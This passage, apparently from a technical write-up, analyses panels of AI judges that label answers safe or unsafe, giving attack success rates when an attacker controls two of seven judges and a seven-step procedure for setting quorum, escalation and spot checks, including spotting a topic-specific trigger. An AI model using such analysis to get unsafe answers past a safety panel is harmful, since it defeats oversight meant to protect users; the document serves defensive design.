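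The study concerned honest judges with a shared bias. When an attacker controls some of the judges, a veto makes one label harder to force and the other easier. Suppose our panel labels answers "safe" or "unsafe" and three "unsafe" votes are enough to reject. An attacker who controls two judges can get an unsafe answer approved 5.8% of the time, compared with 26.3% under majority vote. The same attacker can get a safe answer rejected 67.2% of the time, because only one honest judge has to vote "unsafe" by mistake. Even with no attacker, the panel rejects 14.8% of safe answers. Escalating vetoed items instead of rejecting them avoids most of this damage, but review capacity again becomes a problem.

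### Setting the quorum and the review budget

A developer can combine these results in the following procedure:

1. **Start with a quorum of n − f.** For seven judges and up to two compromised ones, that is five.
2. **Test it on trusted examples.** Collect the real judges' votes on a few hundred items of the kinds an attacker might target. For every possible pair of judges, change both votes to the wrong label and count the results. This includes the judges' actual correlations without requiring a model of them.
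3. **Look at wrong labels that reach the quorum.** If the worst pair produces them on more than 10% of items, no reviewer can rescue a 90% standard, because those items never reach review. The developer then needs better judges, reference material or a higher quorum.
4. **Budget for escalations.** With independent errors and a trigger in 2% of items, a quorum of five sends about 15,300 of every 100,000 items to review. If that is too many, it is safer to label fewer items than to lower the quorum.
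5. **Decide what happens when reviewers fall behind.** Items should wait. The software should never accept the majority label just because the queue is full.
6. **Check some accepted items, including unanimous ones.** If 300 random checks find no errors, the error rate among accepted labels is probably below 1%. A rare trigger can escape such a sample, so the developer should also check items from each topic and source.
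7. **Track escalations by topic, source and judge.** The attack in our specification raises the overall rate only from 14.3% to 15.3%. If the trigger is confined to one topic, however, the rate for those items jumps to 61.4%, which a few dozen items would reveal.

For our panel, the outcome depends mostly on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. If the errors are independent, a quorum of five works as long as reviewers are right at least 93.2% of the time. Under the varying-difficulty model, the panel accepts wrong labels on 16.7% of targeted items at that quorum, so it fails the test in step 3. Only a unanimous vote can then meet both standards, and it sends about 46% of all items to reviewers, who must be right about 95% of the time. The developer would probably do better to improve the judges first than to review that many items that accurately.
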